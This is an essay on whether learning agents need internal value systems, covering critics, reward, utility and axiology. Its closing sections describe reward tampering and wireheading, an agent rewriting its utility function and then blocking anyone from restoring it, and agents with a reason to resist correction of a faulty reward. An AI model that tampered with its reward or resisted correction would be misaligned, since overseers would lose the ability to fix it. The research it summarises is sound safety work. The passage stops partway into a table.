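# Whether a Learning System Needs a Value System, and What Axiology Offers the Design of Artificial Agents

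## What a learning system is and what counts as its value system

A learning system is a machine, program or organism that changes how it acts in response to the results of its earlier actions. Examples include a chess program that plays better after a thousand games than after ten, and a rat that stops taking a bait that made it ill. To improve rather than just change, a system seems to need something that separates better performance from worse. Engineers and philosophers both ask whether that something amounts to a value system, and whether it must belong to the learning system itself.

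Robert W. Jones (2019) argued in a short blog post, *Why do philosophy*, that any learning system "must have a value system", because it must be able to measure its performance and decide what to change and what to leave alone. If it has several things to assess, it may need a vector of values, with a separate number for each. Its builder therefore has to take up axiology, the philosophical study of value. Jones was replying to scientists who call philosophy a waste of time (he cites Neil deGrasse Tyson and Stephen Hawking), and he said that engineering had led him into philosophy.

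Jones also gives simpler examples, such as a Lego servo motor that contains a rotation sensor for feedback control. A robot may need to detect wheel slip and damage, which he calls "pain" in quotation marks, and a more advanced learner may need to track the time it spends searching memory or making deductions. These are all measurements, and a measurement alone is not an evaluation. A rotation sensor reports an angle, which becomes an error only when there is a target angle to compare it with. A damage sensor reports a cracked panel, but the robot needs a further rule to count the crack against whatever it was doing at the time. Russell and Norvig make the same point with chess in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. A program may receive the information that it has checkmated its opponent, but nothing in that information marks the event as good. The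 program also needs a performance standard, a criterion by which its behaviour counts as better or worse.

### The parts of a learning system

In their 1981 report *The Role of the Critic in Learning Systems*, Thomas Dietterich and Bruce Buchanan gave an early account of how a learning system uses such a standard. They divided the system into a performance element, a critic and a learning element. The performance element does the task, such as choosing chess moves or solving equations. The critic compares what the performance element did with the performance standard, and the learning element uses the critic's recommendations to change the performance element.

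Dietterich and Buchanan gave the critic three tasks, which differ greatly in difficulty. It has to evaluate the behaviour, assign credit and blame to the decisions that produced it, and recommend changes. Evaluating a lost game of chess is trivial, since the rules determine who won. But a program that loses after forty moves learns almost nothing from the loss alone, because any of those moves may have been the mistake. If the critic does trace the loss to move 23, it still has to work out what the program should play instead, and in which other positions the same advice holds.

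Russell and Norvig use nearly the same division but add a problem generator, which proposes exploratory actions that may look poor in the short run but could reveal something better. Their critic also does less than Dietterich and Buchanan's. It reports how well the agent is doing, and the learning element works out what to modify. In their example, an automated taxi makes a quick left turn across three lanes of traffic, the critic observes the shocking language of the other drivers, and the learning element formulates a rule that this was a bad action. Whether a given system "has a critic" therefore depends on which description is used, because a component that only emits a score would satisfy Russell and Norvig's but fall well short of Dietterich and Buchanan's.

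Dietterich and Buchanan's example of a full critic comes from LEX, a program by Tom Mitchell and colleagues that learned symbolic integration, which means finding a formula whose derivative is a given expression. LEX started with a set of legal operations and had to learn when to use them. To integrate x cos x by parts, for example, the solver must choose which factor to differentiate. Differentiating x leaves the integral of sin x, which is easy, while differentiating cos x leaves an integral containing x² sin x, which is harder than the original problem. The rules of calculus allow both moves and give no basis for choosing between them.

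The standard in LEX was the shortest known solution. This standard is global because it applies to a complete solution, but the program needed to evaluate single steps. The critic therefore converted it into a local standard. It took the best solution known from a given point in the problem and labelled a step from that point as good if it led to a solution at most slightly longer than that one. The learning element could then generalise from the labelled steps to a rule about when an operation is worth trying.

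The phrase "value system" tends to blur the difference between a criterion and the benchmark used to apply it, but the two are easy to distinguish in LEX. Its designers chose the criterion that shorter solutions are better. The benchmark for each problem was the shortest solution that LEX's own search had found. If the search missed a shorter one, the critic would approve inferior steps even though it was working as designed.

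### Reward, value function, utility function and loss

Later machine learning research uses several technical terms for what a standard or a critic produces, and they are easy to confuse, partly because one of them contains the word "value".

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. Sutton and Barto, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on the subject, call this signal the reward: a single number that the agent receives at each time step, and whose total over the long run it has to maximise. Reward scores immediate results. A value function estimates what is good in the long run. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. In symbols, if the rewards still to come are R₁, R₂ and so on up to a final step T, the return is

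G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T,

and the value of a state is the expected value of G for an agent that starts there and acts in a given way.

Immediate reward and the value function can rank actions differently. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same textbook, describes a robot that collects empty cans. It earns 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or recharge, which earns nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a period of searching brings in two cans on average, a period of waiting brings in half a can, and searching on a low battery runs it flat half the time. Searching now is then worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, waiting is worth 0.5 and recharging is worth 0. A robot that considered only the next reward would wait. But with two periods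 left, waiting twice yields 1, while recharging and then searching yields 2, so the value function ranks recharging first.

Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are predictions of reward and without rewards there would be nothing to predict. Lecture slides based on their book *Reinforcement Learning* call value systems "hedonism with foresight". In that usage a value system is a learned value function, which is much narrower than anything Jones can have meant. An agent could learn from a performance standard without having a value function.

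A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If the outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest sum. Russell and Norvig describe the utility function as an internalisation of the performance measure, the score by which an outsider judges the agent. If the two agree, an agent that maximises its utility also does well by the outsider's measure. The essay *Utility versus Reward function* distinguishes a reward, which the agent receives and which depends on its history of actions and observations, from a utility function, which ranks states of the world. The agent can act to make a high-ranking state more probable, but it never receives utility. For example, a taxi that learns from tips is learning from rewards, while a ranking of all possible trips by speed and safety,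 including trips the taxi will never make, is a utility function.

A program can also behave well without containing a utility function. Russell and Norvig's simplest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. Given a suitable performance measure, no agent could be expected to do better, yet the program represents no utilities. So "the agent has a utility function" may describe a component of the program, or only a pattern that an observer finds in the agent's behaviour.

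Training loss belongs mainly to supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labeled with the correct answer. The loss is a number that measures how far the system's answers are from the correct ones. If the answer is 10 and the system outputs 7, the squared error, a common choice of loss, is 9. Training adjusts the system's internal parameters to reduce the average loss. Loss and reward differ in sign, since a low loss is good and a high reward is good, but the main difference is that computing this kind of loss requires the correct answer. A reward measures only how well the agent's action went, and the agent has to discover whether another would have gone better. The trained system usually neither computes nor receives the loss once it is in use. The correct answers need not come from a teacher. A system that predicts what it will observe next can check its prediction against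 what it then observes, and Russell and Norvig remark that the standard in such cases is, in a sense, the universal one of making predictions that agree with experiment.

### Value in philosophy

Philosophers use the word differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes axiology as concerned mainly with classifying what things are good and how good they are. Axiology also asks how the goodness of different things compares and combines.

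Axiology's best-known distinction is between final and instrumental value. A thing has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to. Money is the usual example of instrumental value. It buys a house near a good school, the school provides an education, and the education may be good for something else. Many philosophers argue that the chain has to end in something good for its own sake. Philosophers often call final value "intrinsic" value, although some keep that word for value that a thing has because of its own properties, independently of its relations to other things.

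Monists hold that only one thing has final value, and pluralists hold that several things do. Both can agree that knowledge is good but disagree about why. John Stuart Mill valued it as a means to happiness, while G. E. Moore counted it among the things that are good in themselves. The dispute is relevant to Jones's suggestion of a vector of values but does not settle whether to use one, because a designer may have practical reasons to keep several measurements separate whatever the correct list of final values is.

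Reward and value function look like engineering counterparts of final and instrumental value. The can-collecting robot is rewarded for cans, and a charged battery matters because it helps the robot collect them. But the resemblance is only structural. A can scores 1 because somebody decided that it should, and nobody supposes that cans in a bin are good for their own sake. The designer presumably wants them for recycling, so the robot's end goal is a means to something else for the designer.

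Not every use of "good" raises the question of final value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that pleasure is good from the claim that something is a good knife. The adjective in "good knife" is attributive, meaning that the thing is good as a knife, just as a good thief is good as a thief. The encyclopedia adds that it makes no sense to call something a good can opener "but only instrumentally". When LEX's critic labels a step good, the label means that the step is good as a step in an integration, and the designers could write that standard without any opinion on what is good for its own sake.

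To that extent Jones's word "forced" is too strong, since an engineer can need a standard without having to do axiology. But even simple cases soon become difficult. Russell and Norvig consider scoring their vacuum cleaner by the average cleanliness of the floor, and point out that two machines can reach the same average, one by doing a mediocre job all the time and the other by cleaning energetically between long breaks. They call the question of which is preferable a deep philosophical one, and compare it to the choice between a reckless life of highs and lows and a safe but humdrum one, and between an economy in which everyone lives in moderate poverty and one in which some live in plenty while others are very poor. These questions are about how goods combine across times and people, and whoever writes the score has answered them, perhaps without noticing.

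### Three senses of needing a value system

The claim that a learning system needs a value system can mean at least three things. On the weakest reading, a performance standard has to exist somewhere, whether in the rules of a game, a set of examples with answers, or the judgement of a human trainer. A stronger reading requires a critic inside the agent that applies such a standard to the agent's behaviour. The strongest requires the agent to have ends of its own, which it seeks or protects itself, rather than only being scored on its designer's. Jones says that the system must be able to measure its performance and must decide what to change, which best fits the second reading. His talk of robot "pain" suggests the third, though he puts the word in quotation marks, perhaps to avoid a literal claim.

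A thermostat can hold a criterion and apply it without learning anything. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, and it compares the room's temperature with that figure and switches the heating on or off. It does not check how well it controls the temperature, so if it hangs beside a radiator and the rest of the house stays cold, it will go on switching in the same way. The household has a standard for the thermostat's performance, since it wants warm rooms and a low bill, but the thermostat itself has none. If someone adds a circuit that records how far the room overshoots 20 degrees and turns the heating off a little earlier the next time, the device gains a rudimentary critic and begins to learn. It has not obviously acquired any ends, however. If someone turns the dial to 15, it works towards 15, and nothing in it favours the old setting or resists the new one.

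Some would reply that a thermostat does seek its set temperature, in the only sense of "seek" that science needs. *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) returns to a similar twentieth-century dispute between the philosopher Hans Jonas and cybernetics, the study of seemingly self-controlled systems. Jonas argued that cybernetics had failed to give a scientific account of purpose, and that our grounds for believing in purposes lie in experience, not in scientific explanation. If steering towards a set point is enough for having an end, then even a thermostat has an end of its own before it learns anything. If something more is needed, then adding a working critic to a system is not enough to give it ends of its own.

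The rules of chess define winning, so the standard for a chess program is never in doubt, but the location of the critic can vary. If a program revises its estimates of positions after every game, the critic is part of the player. Another program may come from what Sutton and Barto call an evolutionary method, in which a large number of fixed programs play, an outside procedure keeps the highest scorers together with random variations of them, and the process repeats. Play improves from generation to generation, although no player learns during its existence or contains any part that assesses its play. The procedure as a whole does evaluate, but crudely, because it scores entire players without assigning blame to particular moves. Whether "the learning system" contains a critic therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to the player or to the whole arrangement that produces players.

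Chess also shows how what a program pursues can differ from what its designer wants. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for everything else. It warns against extra rewards for taking pieces, since the program might then find ways to take pieces even if it loses the game. A cautious description of such a program is that its designer wrote down the wrong standard and the program is following it. The stronger claim that capturing has become the program's own end would need further evidence, for instance that it keeps taking pieces after the reward for them has stopped.

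The female sphex wasp digs a burrow, stings a caterpillar and drags it to the entrance. She goes in to check the burrow, then drags the caterpillar inside and lays her eggs, so that the young have food when they hatch. In Russell and Norvig's account, if an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step, and she continues with the same plan even after dozens of such interventions. If any creature has ends of its own, an insect providing for its offspring is a fair candidate, but in this account the wasp has no critic that could discover that her plan is failing.

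Many other animals do learn, and Russell and Norvig suggest that pain and hunger work in them as hard-wired performance standards. Sutton and Barto draw the boundary of an agent around what it can change at will. An animal's rewards therefore count as external to the agent, even though the animal's body computes them, because the part of the animal that learns cannot decide that a burn will feel pleasant.

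Jonas thought that living things have purposes whether or not they learn. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter*, reconstruct his argument from several ideas, including that it is implausible that only humans have purposes, since they evolved from other animals, and that metabolism distinguishes beings that act purposively. They were responding to recent doubts about how philosophers of mind use Jonas's work, and his argument remains contested. If he was right, the wasp has purposes of its own and the improved thermostat has none, although only the thermostat learns from its mistakes.

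## The view that every learning system needs an internal value system

Some roboticists, neuroscientists and theorists of evolution hold that anything that learns must have its own way of telling good results from bad. They call this a value system, and they mostly mean a critic inside the agent. Their argument has five steps.

1. Learning is change for the better.
2. Observations alone do not show which results are better.
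3. So something has to rank the results.
4. An autonomous agent cannot wait for someone outside it to supply the ranking.
5. So the ranking has to take place inside the agent.

The first three steps support having a performance standard, but it could be outside the agent, such as a referee or a file of correct answers. Only the claim about autonomy gives a reason to put a critic inside the agent. None of the steps gives the agent ends of its own.

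### Why learning seems to need a standard

Tom Mitchell, one of the builders of LEX, wrote in his textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) that a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, as judged by some performance measure, improves with that experience. For a chess program, the tasks are games, the measure might be the share of games won, and the experience might be practice against itself. Whether a program has learned therefore depends on the measure. A program that starts to capture more pieces but win fewer games has learned if the measure is captures, but has got worse if the measure is wins. Mitchell's definition does not require the program to have any access to the measure, so a researcher could keep the tally of wins in a notebook.

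The definition is also narrower than ordinary usage. A pianist who practises a passage with the wrong fingering learns the wrong fingering, and a child who avoids all dogs after one bite has also learned something, although neither is better off. If learning is any lasting change caused by experience, it need not be an improvement. A defender could reply that something did improve, such as the pianist's fluency or the child's feeling of safety. That reply makes the premise hard to refute, because almost any change is an improvement on some measure. Learning rules that use no critic are a more serious problem for the view.

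The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results about the limits of learning and search, seem to support the claim that observations do not show what is better. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learning methods have the same average error rate on unseen cases if every possible relation between questions and answers is given equal weight. Suppose a rat's foods differ only in colour, smell and size, each of which takes two forms, so there are eight kinds of food. The rat has eaten seven of them without harm. The eighth may be safe or poisonous, and both possibilities fit everything the rat has observed. If they are equally likely, a rat that expects the eighth food to resemble the others will be right no more often than a rat that expects the opposite.

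To do better, the rat needs to assume something, such as that similar foods have similar effects. But this assumption concerns what the world is like, not what is good. A rat might predict perfectly which foods cause illness and still have no reason to avoid them if it had no standard, internal or external, by which illness is worse than health. Wolpert's proof also assumes a measure of error, so it cannot show that a learner needs one.

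Jones (2013) had made a related claim about science six years before his post on philosophy. Science cannot be value-free, he wrote, because a scientist without values could not decide which theory to believe, which experiment to do next or even what to think next. He counted logic, evidence and consistency among the things a scientist might value. Wolpert's result gives some support to the claim about belief, since data alone do not select a theory. Yet an assumption can narrow the choice of theories without ranking them. For example, a program that can only fit straight lines to its data never compares lines with curves. Choosing an experiment, however, is an action, and a scientist who does not choose at random needs some way to rank the options.

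A companion theorem, which Wolpert published with William Macready in 1997, fits the argument less well. It concerns the search for the option with the best score. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to options, a method that moves towards higher scores does no better than one that moves towards lower scores, as long as neither tries the same option twice. Following a critic's evaluations therefore brings no advantage across all conceivable worlds, but it does in a world with regularities, where food that made an animal ill yesterday will probably do so tomorrow. A critic is useful only if some process has adapted it to its environment.

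For animals, that process is natural selection, which complicates the claim that something has to rank results. Animals that find food leave more offspring than those that do not, but nobody compares the two groups, and no list of criteria exists. If this counts as ranking, the claim is easy to defend but weak, because any process that keeps some variants and loses others satisfies it. If ranking requires a criterion that some part of the system represents and applies, evolution is a counterexample, provided an evolving species counts as a learning system.

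### Why an agent might have to carry its own critic

An individual animal cannot learn much directly from natural selection, because the decisive result is often its own death. Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology (the study of knowledge as a product of evolution), held that organisms have therefore evolved "vicarious selectors". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes these as inner stand-ins for natural selection that reject a bad action before it can kill the organism. For example, a bitter taste can make an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it.

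Vicarious selectors make mistakes. For example, some poisonous fruit tastes sweet. But natural selection removes organisms whose selectors err systematically, and evolution adds more selectors to the crude early ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, and an animal that can foresee the pain when it sees the bush can avoid touching it. Campbell called this arrangement a nested hierarchy. Heylighen stresses that the hierarchy never combines its selectors' evaluations into a single number.

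Many of these selectors are not critics, however. An animal that spits out a berry has selected a better response to that berry, but it has learned only if it leaves the bush alone next time. Heylighen counts even a cell membrane as a primitive value system because it admits nutrients and keeps out toxins. A membrane can do that without learning. He traces value to the need of living things to maintain themselves, so on his account organisms have ends of their own whether or not they learn. For the argument from learning, his account supports only the more modest claim that an animal that does learn already has internal evaluations to learn from.

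Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that at least one such evaluator must be innate. An animal cannot detect pleasure and pain in its physical environment, so it needs a mechanism, which they call a motivation system, whose evaluations correlate at least roughly with how the animal's actions affect its reproductive success. To learn this system, the animal would need another motivation system to evaluate the changes made, and if every motivation system had to be learned, the regress would be infinite.

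If every kind of learning needs an evaluator, the regress has to stop somewhere, but not necessarily inside the learner. A human trainer who scores a program's moves also stops the regress, because the program can use the scores without first learning the trainer's judgement. Batali and Grundy mention a similar case, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan's 1987 model of how learning can affect evolution. In that model, the standard and the critic were both outside the learner, since the experimenters determined each organism's fitness and decided when it had found the solution and should stop learning.

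The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman gave the view much of its vocabulary. His theory of neuronal group selection treats the development of an individual brain as similar to evolution, in that the brain strengthens the connections that took part in successful behaviour. A value system determines which behaviour counts as successful. Rohde and Di Paolo, in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*, illustrate the idea with a value system for reaching, which becomes active when the hand comes close to its target. The signal does not specify which muscles to use, so the same value system can serve arms of different lengths and strengths, whereas a fixed sequence of muscle commands would suit only one. According to the theory, evolution specifies these value systems before birth, and the signals they produce do not change them.

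Some physiological evidence supports the theory. Activity in groups of cells in the brain stem and limbic system corresponds to salient events in the animal's surroundings, and these cells modulate changes in cortical connections. Rohde and Di Paolo accept the correspondence but, partly because of an experiment with a simulated robot, they question whether it shows that a separate part of the brain does the judging.

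Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier brought Edelman's idea into robotics. In their book *Understanding Intelligence*, they made it a design principle that an autonomous and situated agent needs "a means of 'judging' what is good for it and what is not". A situated agent is, roughly, one that gets its information through its own sensors as it interacts with its surroundings. Such a robot often has nobody to tell it how it is doing, so Pfeifer and Scheier have it supervise itself through a value system.

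Proponents of this view admit a trade-off, according to Rohde and Di Paolo. A very specific value system leaves the agent little flexibility, while a very general one does not narrow down its behaviour enough. Suppose a robot's value signal becomes active only when its gripper closes on a red cube. The robot may learn to grasp red cubes quickly, but it has no basis for learning anything else. If the signal instead becomes active whenever the robot's sensor readings change, the robot could activate it by grasping cubes, knocking them over or spinning on the spot. So a designer who accepts that the robot needs a value system must still decide what that system should respond to, which depends on what the robot is for and where it will work.

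The strength of the claim about autonomy depends on the agent's circumstances. The rules of chess always determine whether a chess program has won. A system that learns under supervision and stops learning once deployed needs no critic after the supervisor has left. The claim is strongest for an agent that must keep learning where nobody can score it, or where the score would come too late to be useful. Most animals are in that position for most of their lives, and so is a robot exploring a distant planet with long communication delays. The argument does support an internal critic for these agents, though evolution or a designer may have set the standard the critic applies.

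Julia Haas, a philosopher and research scientist at DeepMind, makes a broader claim about minds. *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk she gave, describes her view that people usually credit the mind with two basic functions, reasoning and feeling, and overlook a third, evaluation. She cites research which suggests that attributing value drives even something as basic as where the eyes fixate. If she is right, evaluation affects what a person looks at and thinks about, rather than beginning after perception and reasoning have finished. Jones's remark about deciding what to think next fits this picture. But her evidence concerns existing minds, and evolution may have given humans a pervasive system of evaluation that a simpler learner could do without.

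### Simulated agents that inherit a critic

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could occur if natural selection were the only feedback. Their simulated agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls, and trees for shelter. Each agent had two small neural networks, programs that turn inputs into outputs through adjustable connection weights. An action network turned what the agent sensed into a movement, and an evaluation network turned the same information into a number for how good the agent's situation was.

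Agents inherited both networks from their parents, but only the action network changed during life. After each step, the agent compared its current evaluation score with the previous one. If the score had risen, the learning rule made the action just taken more likely in similar situations, and if it had fallen, less likely. For example, an agent that scored its situation at 0.4, moved onto a plant and scored the new situation at 0.6 would become more inclined to approach plants. The scores were not guaranteed to be sensible. An agent whose evaluation network gave high scores to the presence of carnivores would learn to approach them and would probably die before passing that network on.

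Ackley and Littman compared this population with four others: one that learned but did not evolve, one that evolved but did not learn, one with fixed random weights, and one whose agents moved at random. Populations that both learned and evolved survived to the end of the simulation more often than those that did only one.

The original paper reported no statistical tests, no measure of variation and too few settings for others to reproduce it exactly. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials for each population. A trial ended when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps. They also tested agents that used short ordered lists of soft if-then rules instead of neural networks.

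| Population | Mean survival in steps | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Neural networks, learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Neural networks, evolution only | 837 | 92 |
| Neural networks, fixed weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Rule lists, learning and evolution | 1,277 | 902 |
| Rule lists, learning only | 1,149 | 551 |
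| Rule lists, evolution only | 1,013 | 254 |

With both kinds of agent, learning with evolution comes first, learning alone second and evolution alone last, the same order that Ackley and Littman reported. But an inherited critic seems to contribute fairly little to this. The agents that only learned also had evaluators, which natural selection could not have shaped because these agents inherited nothing. Even so, the neural populations that only learned outlived the ones with fixed weights by 110 steps on average. Adding inheritance gained 61 more steps, or 6 per cent, and some of that may have come from inheriting a better initial action network. Replacing the neural networks with rule lists gained 202 steps, more than three times as much as adding inheritance.

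Two thousand steps may be too short for evolution to do much, which would also explain why the neural agents that evolved without learning did worse than agents that moved at random. Ackley and Littman followed one successful population for millions of steps and reported two slower effects. In the Baldwin effect, behaviour that agents at first had to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually became innate. In the other, which they called shielding, agents already behave well by instinct, so poor learning does them little harm and natural selection no longer corrects it. An inherited critic therefore stays accurate only as long as the agents' survival depends on what they learn from it.

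Neither study directly tests whether learning requires a critic. Every agent that learned had an evaluation network, and the agents without a working critic did not learn at all. A test would need agents that learn in some other way, or that learn from scores an outside judge supplies. The simulations do show that natural selection can produce an internal critic useful to the agent, without a designer choosing the scores.

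Even that was easier in Ackley and Littman's simulation than it would be for an animal. Batali and Grundy point out that the evaluation networks received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced. An evaluator that scored health and energy highly would already be close to correct. Batali and Grundy gave no such hints in their own simulations. Their agents lived in abstract worlds with sixteen states and four actions, and received only the number of the current state, in binary. In the easiest world, each action flipped one of the four digits, and states with exactly two 1s were the best for fitness, but nothing in the input marked them as good.

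In some of these worlds, but not others, the populations evolved fairly accurate motivation systems and learners did better than agents whose behaviour was wholly innate. The successful motivation systems also contained systematic distortions, which often improved the agents' behaviour by exploiting regularities in the world or making its important features easier to learn. So an agent may do better with a critic that misrepresents the standard in the right way than with an accurate one.

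### What an inner critic should reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explain why a distorted standard could help. They begin by separating two things that reinforcement learning often treats as one. A fitness function scores an agent's whole life from the outside, while a reward function supplies the signals from which the agent learns along the way. The best reward function for a given agent is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness across the environments in which the agent might find itself. In symbols, if h is the history of an agent's life when it learns from reward function r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life, then

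r* = the r that maximises the expected value of F(h).

This definition does not require r* to resemble F. To find out whether it does, Singh and colleagues put a learning agent in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from one life to the next. An agent's fitness rose by 1 for every time step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and let the agents live for 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

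Many reward functions led to higher fitness than the best one that responded only to hunger, and all of them penalised thirst. The most successful gave a hungry agent −0.01 if it was not thirsty and −0.05 if it was. Larger penalties for thirst did worse, because the agents avoided thirst so carefully that they ate too rarely. Given enough time, an agent rewarded only for eating should discover that it has to drink first. A built-in penalty for thirst presumably saves it much of that time, which matters because its life is finite.

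A second experiment produced something like curiosity. The agent could open two boxes, and had one step after opening a box to eat the food inside before it escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that period could raise its fitness. Singh and colleagues searched about 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalized a hungry agent slightly less for a half-open box (−0.01) than for the alternatives (−0.05). Agents with this reward kept opening the empty boxes and were ready to eat when food appeared, while agents whose reward tracked only fitness had to start learning about boxes at that point.

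These experiments show that an agent can do better by an outsider's standard because its own inner standard is different. They do not show that evolution would arrive at the same rewards, since the researchers chose the fitness function, the environments and the range of possible rewards, then searched that whole range for the best one. The results also complicate the distinction between final and instrumental value. Measured by fitness, water is only a means to eating, but the agent is rewarded for relieving its thirst whether or not it then eats.

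Singh and colleagues argue that all of an animal's rewards are internal because its own body generates them, for example through the dopamine system. But like Sutton and Barto, they place the critic outside the part of the animal that learns. The critic therefore counts as the internal value system that the argument requires only if "the agent" means the whole organism rather than just the part that learns.

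Evolution can also shape such rewards without a researcher searching for them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation of agents that are born, reproduce and die. The agents evolved smaller rewards for movement when food was scarcer or changed place periodically. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving. This resembles shielding, because in both cases selection had stopped acting on the agents' inner standard. The rewards for less important foods were also less stable than those for normal food.

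An agent can learn some of its inner standards instead of inheriting them all. Jones described a small mobile robot that started with a single utility, its own longevity, and learned a network of intermediate values from it. Jones then gave these values plausible names. The robot's learning is consistent with Batali and Grundy's regress argument, which requires only one evaluator that the agent did not learn.

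## The view that the standard should stay outside the agent

An agent that contains its own critic may be able to interfere with it. If a robot can rewrite the part of its program that scores its work, it can raise its score without working any better. Computer scientists call it wireheading when an agent raises its score by altering the signal or the standard. One response is to keep the performance standard where the agent cannot change it. The critic that applies the standard can still be inside the agent, and the view does not depend on whether the agent has ends of its own.

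Russell and Norvig argue in *Intelligent Agents* that the standard should stay outside the agent. They write that a measure of success should evaluate states of the environment, not states of the agent. An agent judged by its own opinion of its performance could succeed perfectly by deluding itself. Their human example is sour grapes, such as deciding after failing to win a Nobel Prize that one never wanted it. They add that a learning agent's standard must be fixed and thought of as "outside the agent altogether", because the agent must not modify it to fit its own behaviour. A chess program that redefined victory after each defeat would soon have a perfect record without playing any better.

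"Outside" here means beyond the agent's control, so an animal's hunger can qualify even though it arises inside the body. The arrangement fails if the animal finds another way to produce the reward signal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains. Rats that could stimulate themselves by pressing a button quickly became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep.

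Everitt and colleagues distinguish between tampering with the function that computes the reward and tampering with the information it receives. A chess program might rewrite the rule that a win scores 1, or it might leave the rule alone and feed it a picture of a won game. Keeping the rule on another computer prevents only the rewriting. In some versions of the video game Super Mario, certain sequences of moves let the player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent may be able to change even a score that looks out of reach.

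### Judging a change by the old standard or the new one

Whether an agent that can alter its standard has any reason to do so depends on which standard it uses to evaluate the alteration. Suppose a robot can collect two goods, cans and bottles. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the amounts it gains at each future step, written as pairs, and let θ₁, θ₂ and so on be the weights that it will then give to cans and bottles. Multiplying each amount by its weight and adding the results gives the score for a step, written θ · x. A robot that judges its future by the weights it will have later maximises

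θ₁ · x₁ + θ₂ · x₂ + θ₃ · x₃ + …

A robot that judges by its present weights, θ₀, maximises

θ₀ · x₁ + θ₀ · x₂ + θ₀ · x₃ + …

Suppose the robot's present weights are (1, 0), so it counts cans and ignores bottles. If it keeps these weights, it will collect 10 cans and 2 bottles. If it switches to (0, 1), it will collect 1 can and 50 bottles. When each outcome is scored by the weights the robot would end up with, switching scores 50 and keeping scores 10. When both are scored by its present weights, switching scores only 1 and keeping still scores 10.

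The 50 and the 10 measure different things, so the larger number does not show that the robot has done better. A robot that judges by its later weights does not have to collect bottles. It could set its weights to (1,000, 0), collect the same 10 cans as before and score 10,000. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an extreme case. A chess-playing agent enters its moves as text, and a bug in the interface lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Its only remaining goal is then to prevent anyone from restoring the old function.

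Judging by the present standard removes the reason for such changes. Bill Hibbard proved a version of this claim in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that if an agent modifies itself only when doing so is strictly better by its present utility function, it has an optimal way of behaving that involves no self-modification. Everitt and colleagues went further in 2016 by defining agents for which every optimal way of behaving is essentially free of self-modification. This is a better guarantee for a designer, because an agent with several equally good options might choose any of them. Both results support Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that an agent will usually try to preserve its goals, since its future self is more likely to achieve a goal it still has.

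The agent also has to foresee how a new standard would change its behaviour. Suppose the robot judges by its present weights but assumes that it will collect 10 cans whatever its weights are. It then has no reason to avoid switching to bottles, even though the switch would be a disaster by its present standard. The 2016 paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates them with its current utility function.

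Even a robot that meets both conditions may accept a bribe. If someone offered it 20 extra cans to switch, it would end up with 21 cans and 50 bottles, which beats 10 cans by its present weights. The proofs exclude such cases by assuming that the rest of the world does not respond to a change in the agent's standard. In practice, other people or machines might. For example, an agent could have a reason to adopt a more cooperative standard if others could inspect it and would then cooperate in return.

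These results weaken Russell and Norvig's case for keeping the standard out of reach, at least for idealised agents that plan perfectly. An agent can contain its standard and be able to edit it without having any reason to wirehead, but only if it judges each proposed edit by its current standard.

### When the fixed standard is wrong

An agent that protects its standard will also protect any mistakes in it. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner that is scored on how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. It can maximise its score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. The machine does this without tampering with its standard or its sensors, so it is not wireheading. The designer chose the wrong measure, and Russell and Norvig recommend rewarding a clean floor instead. But a machine that judged this correction by its present standard would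 have a reason to prevent it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem in their 2021 paper with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent change the function itself, by switching the weight on rocks or on diamonds between −1 and +1. How the agent behaves depends on how it judges:

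| How the agent judges | What it does |
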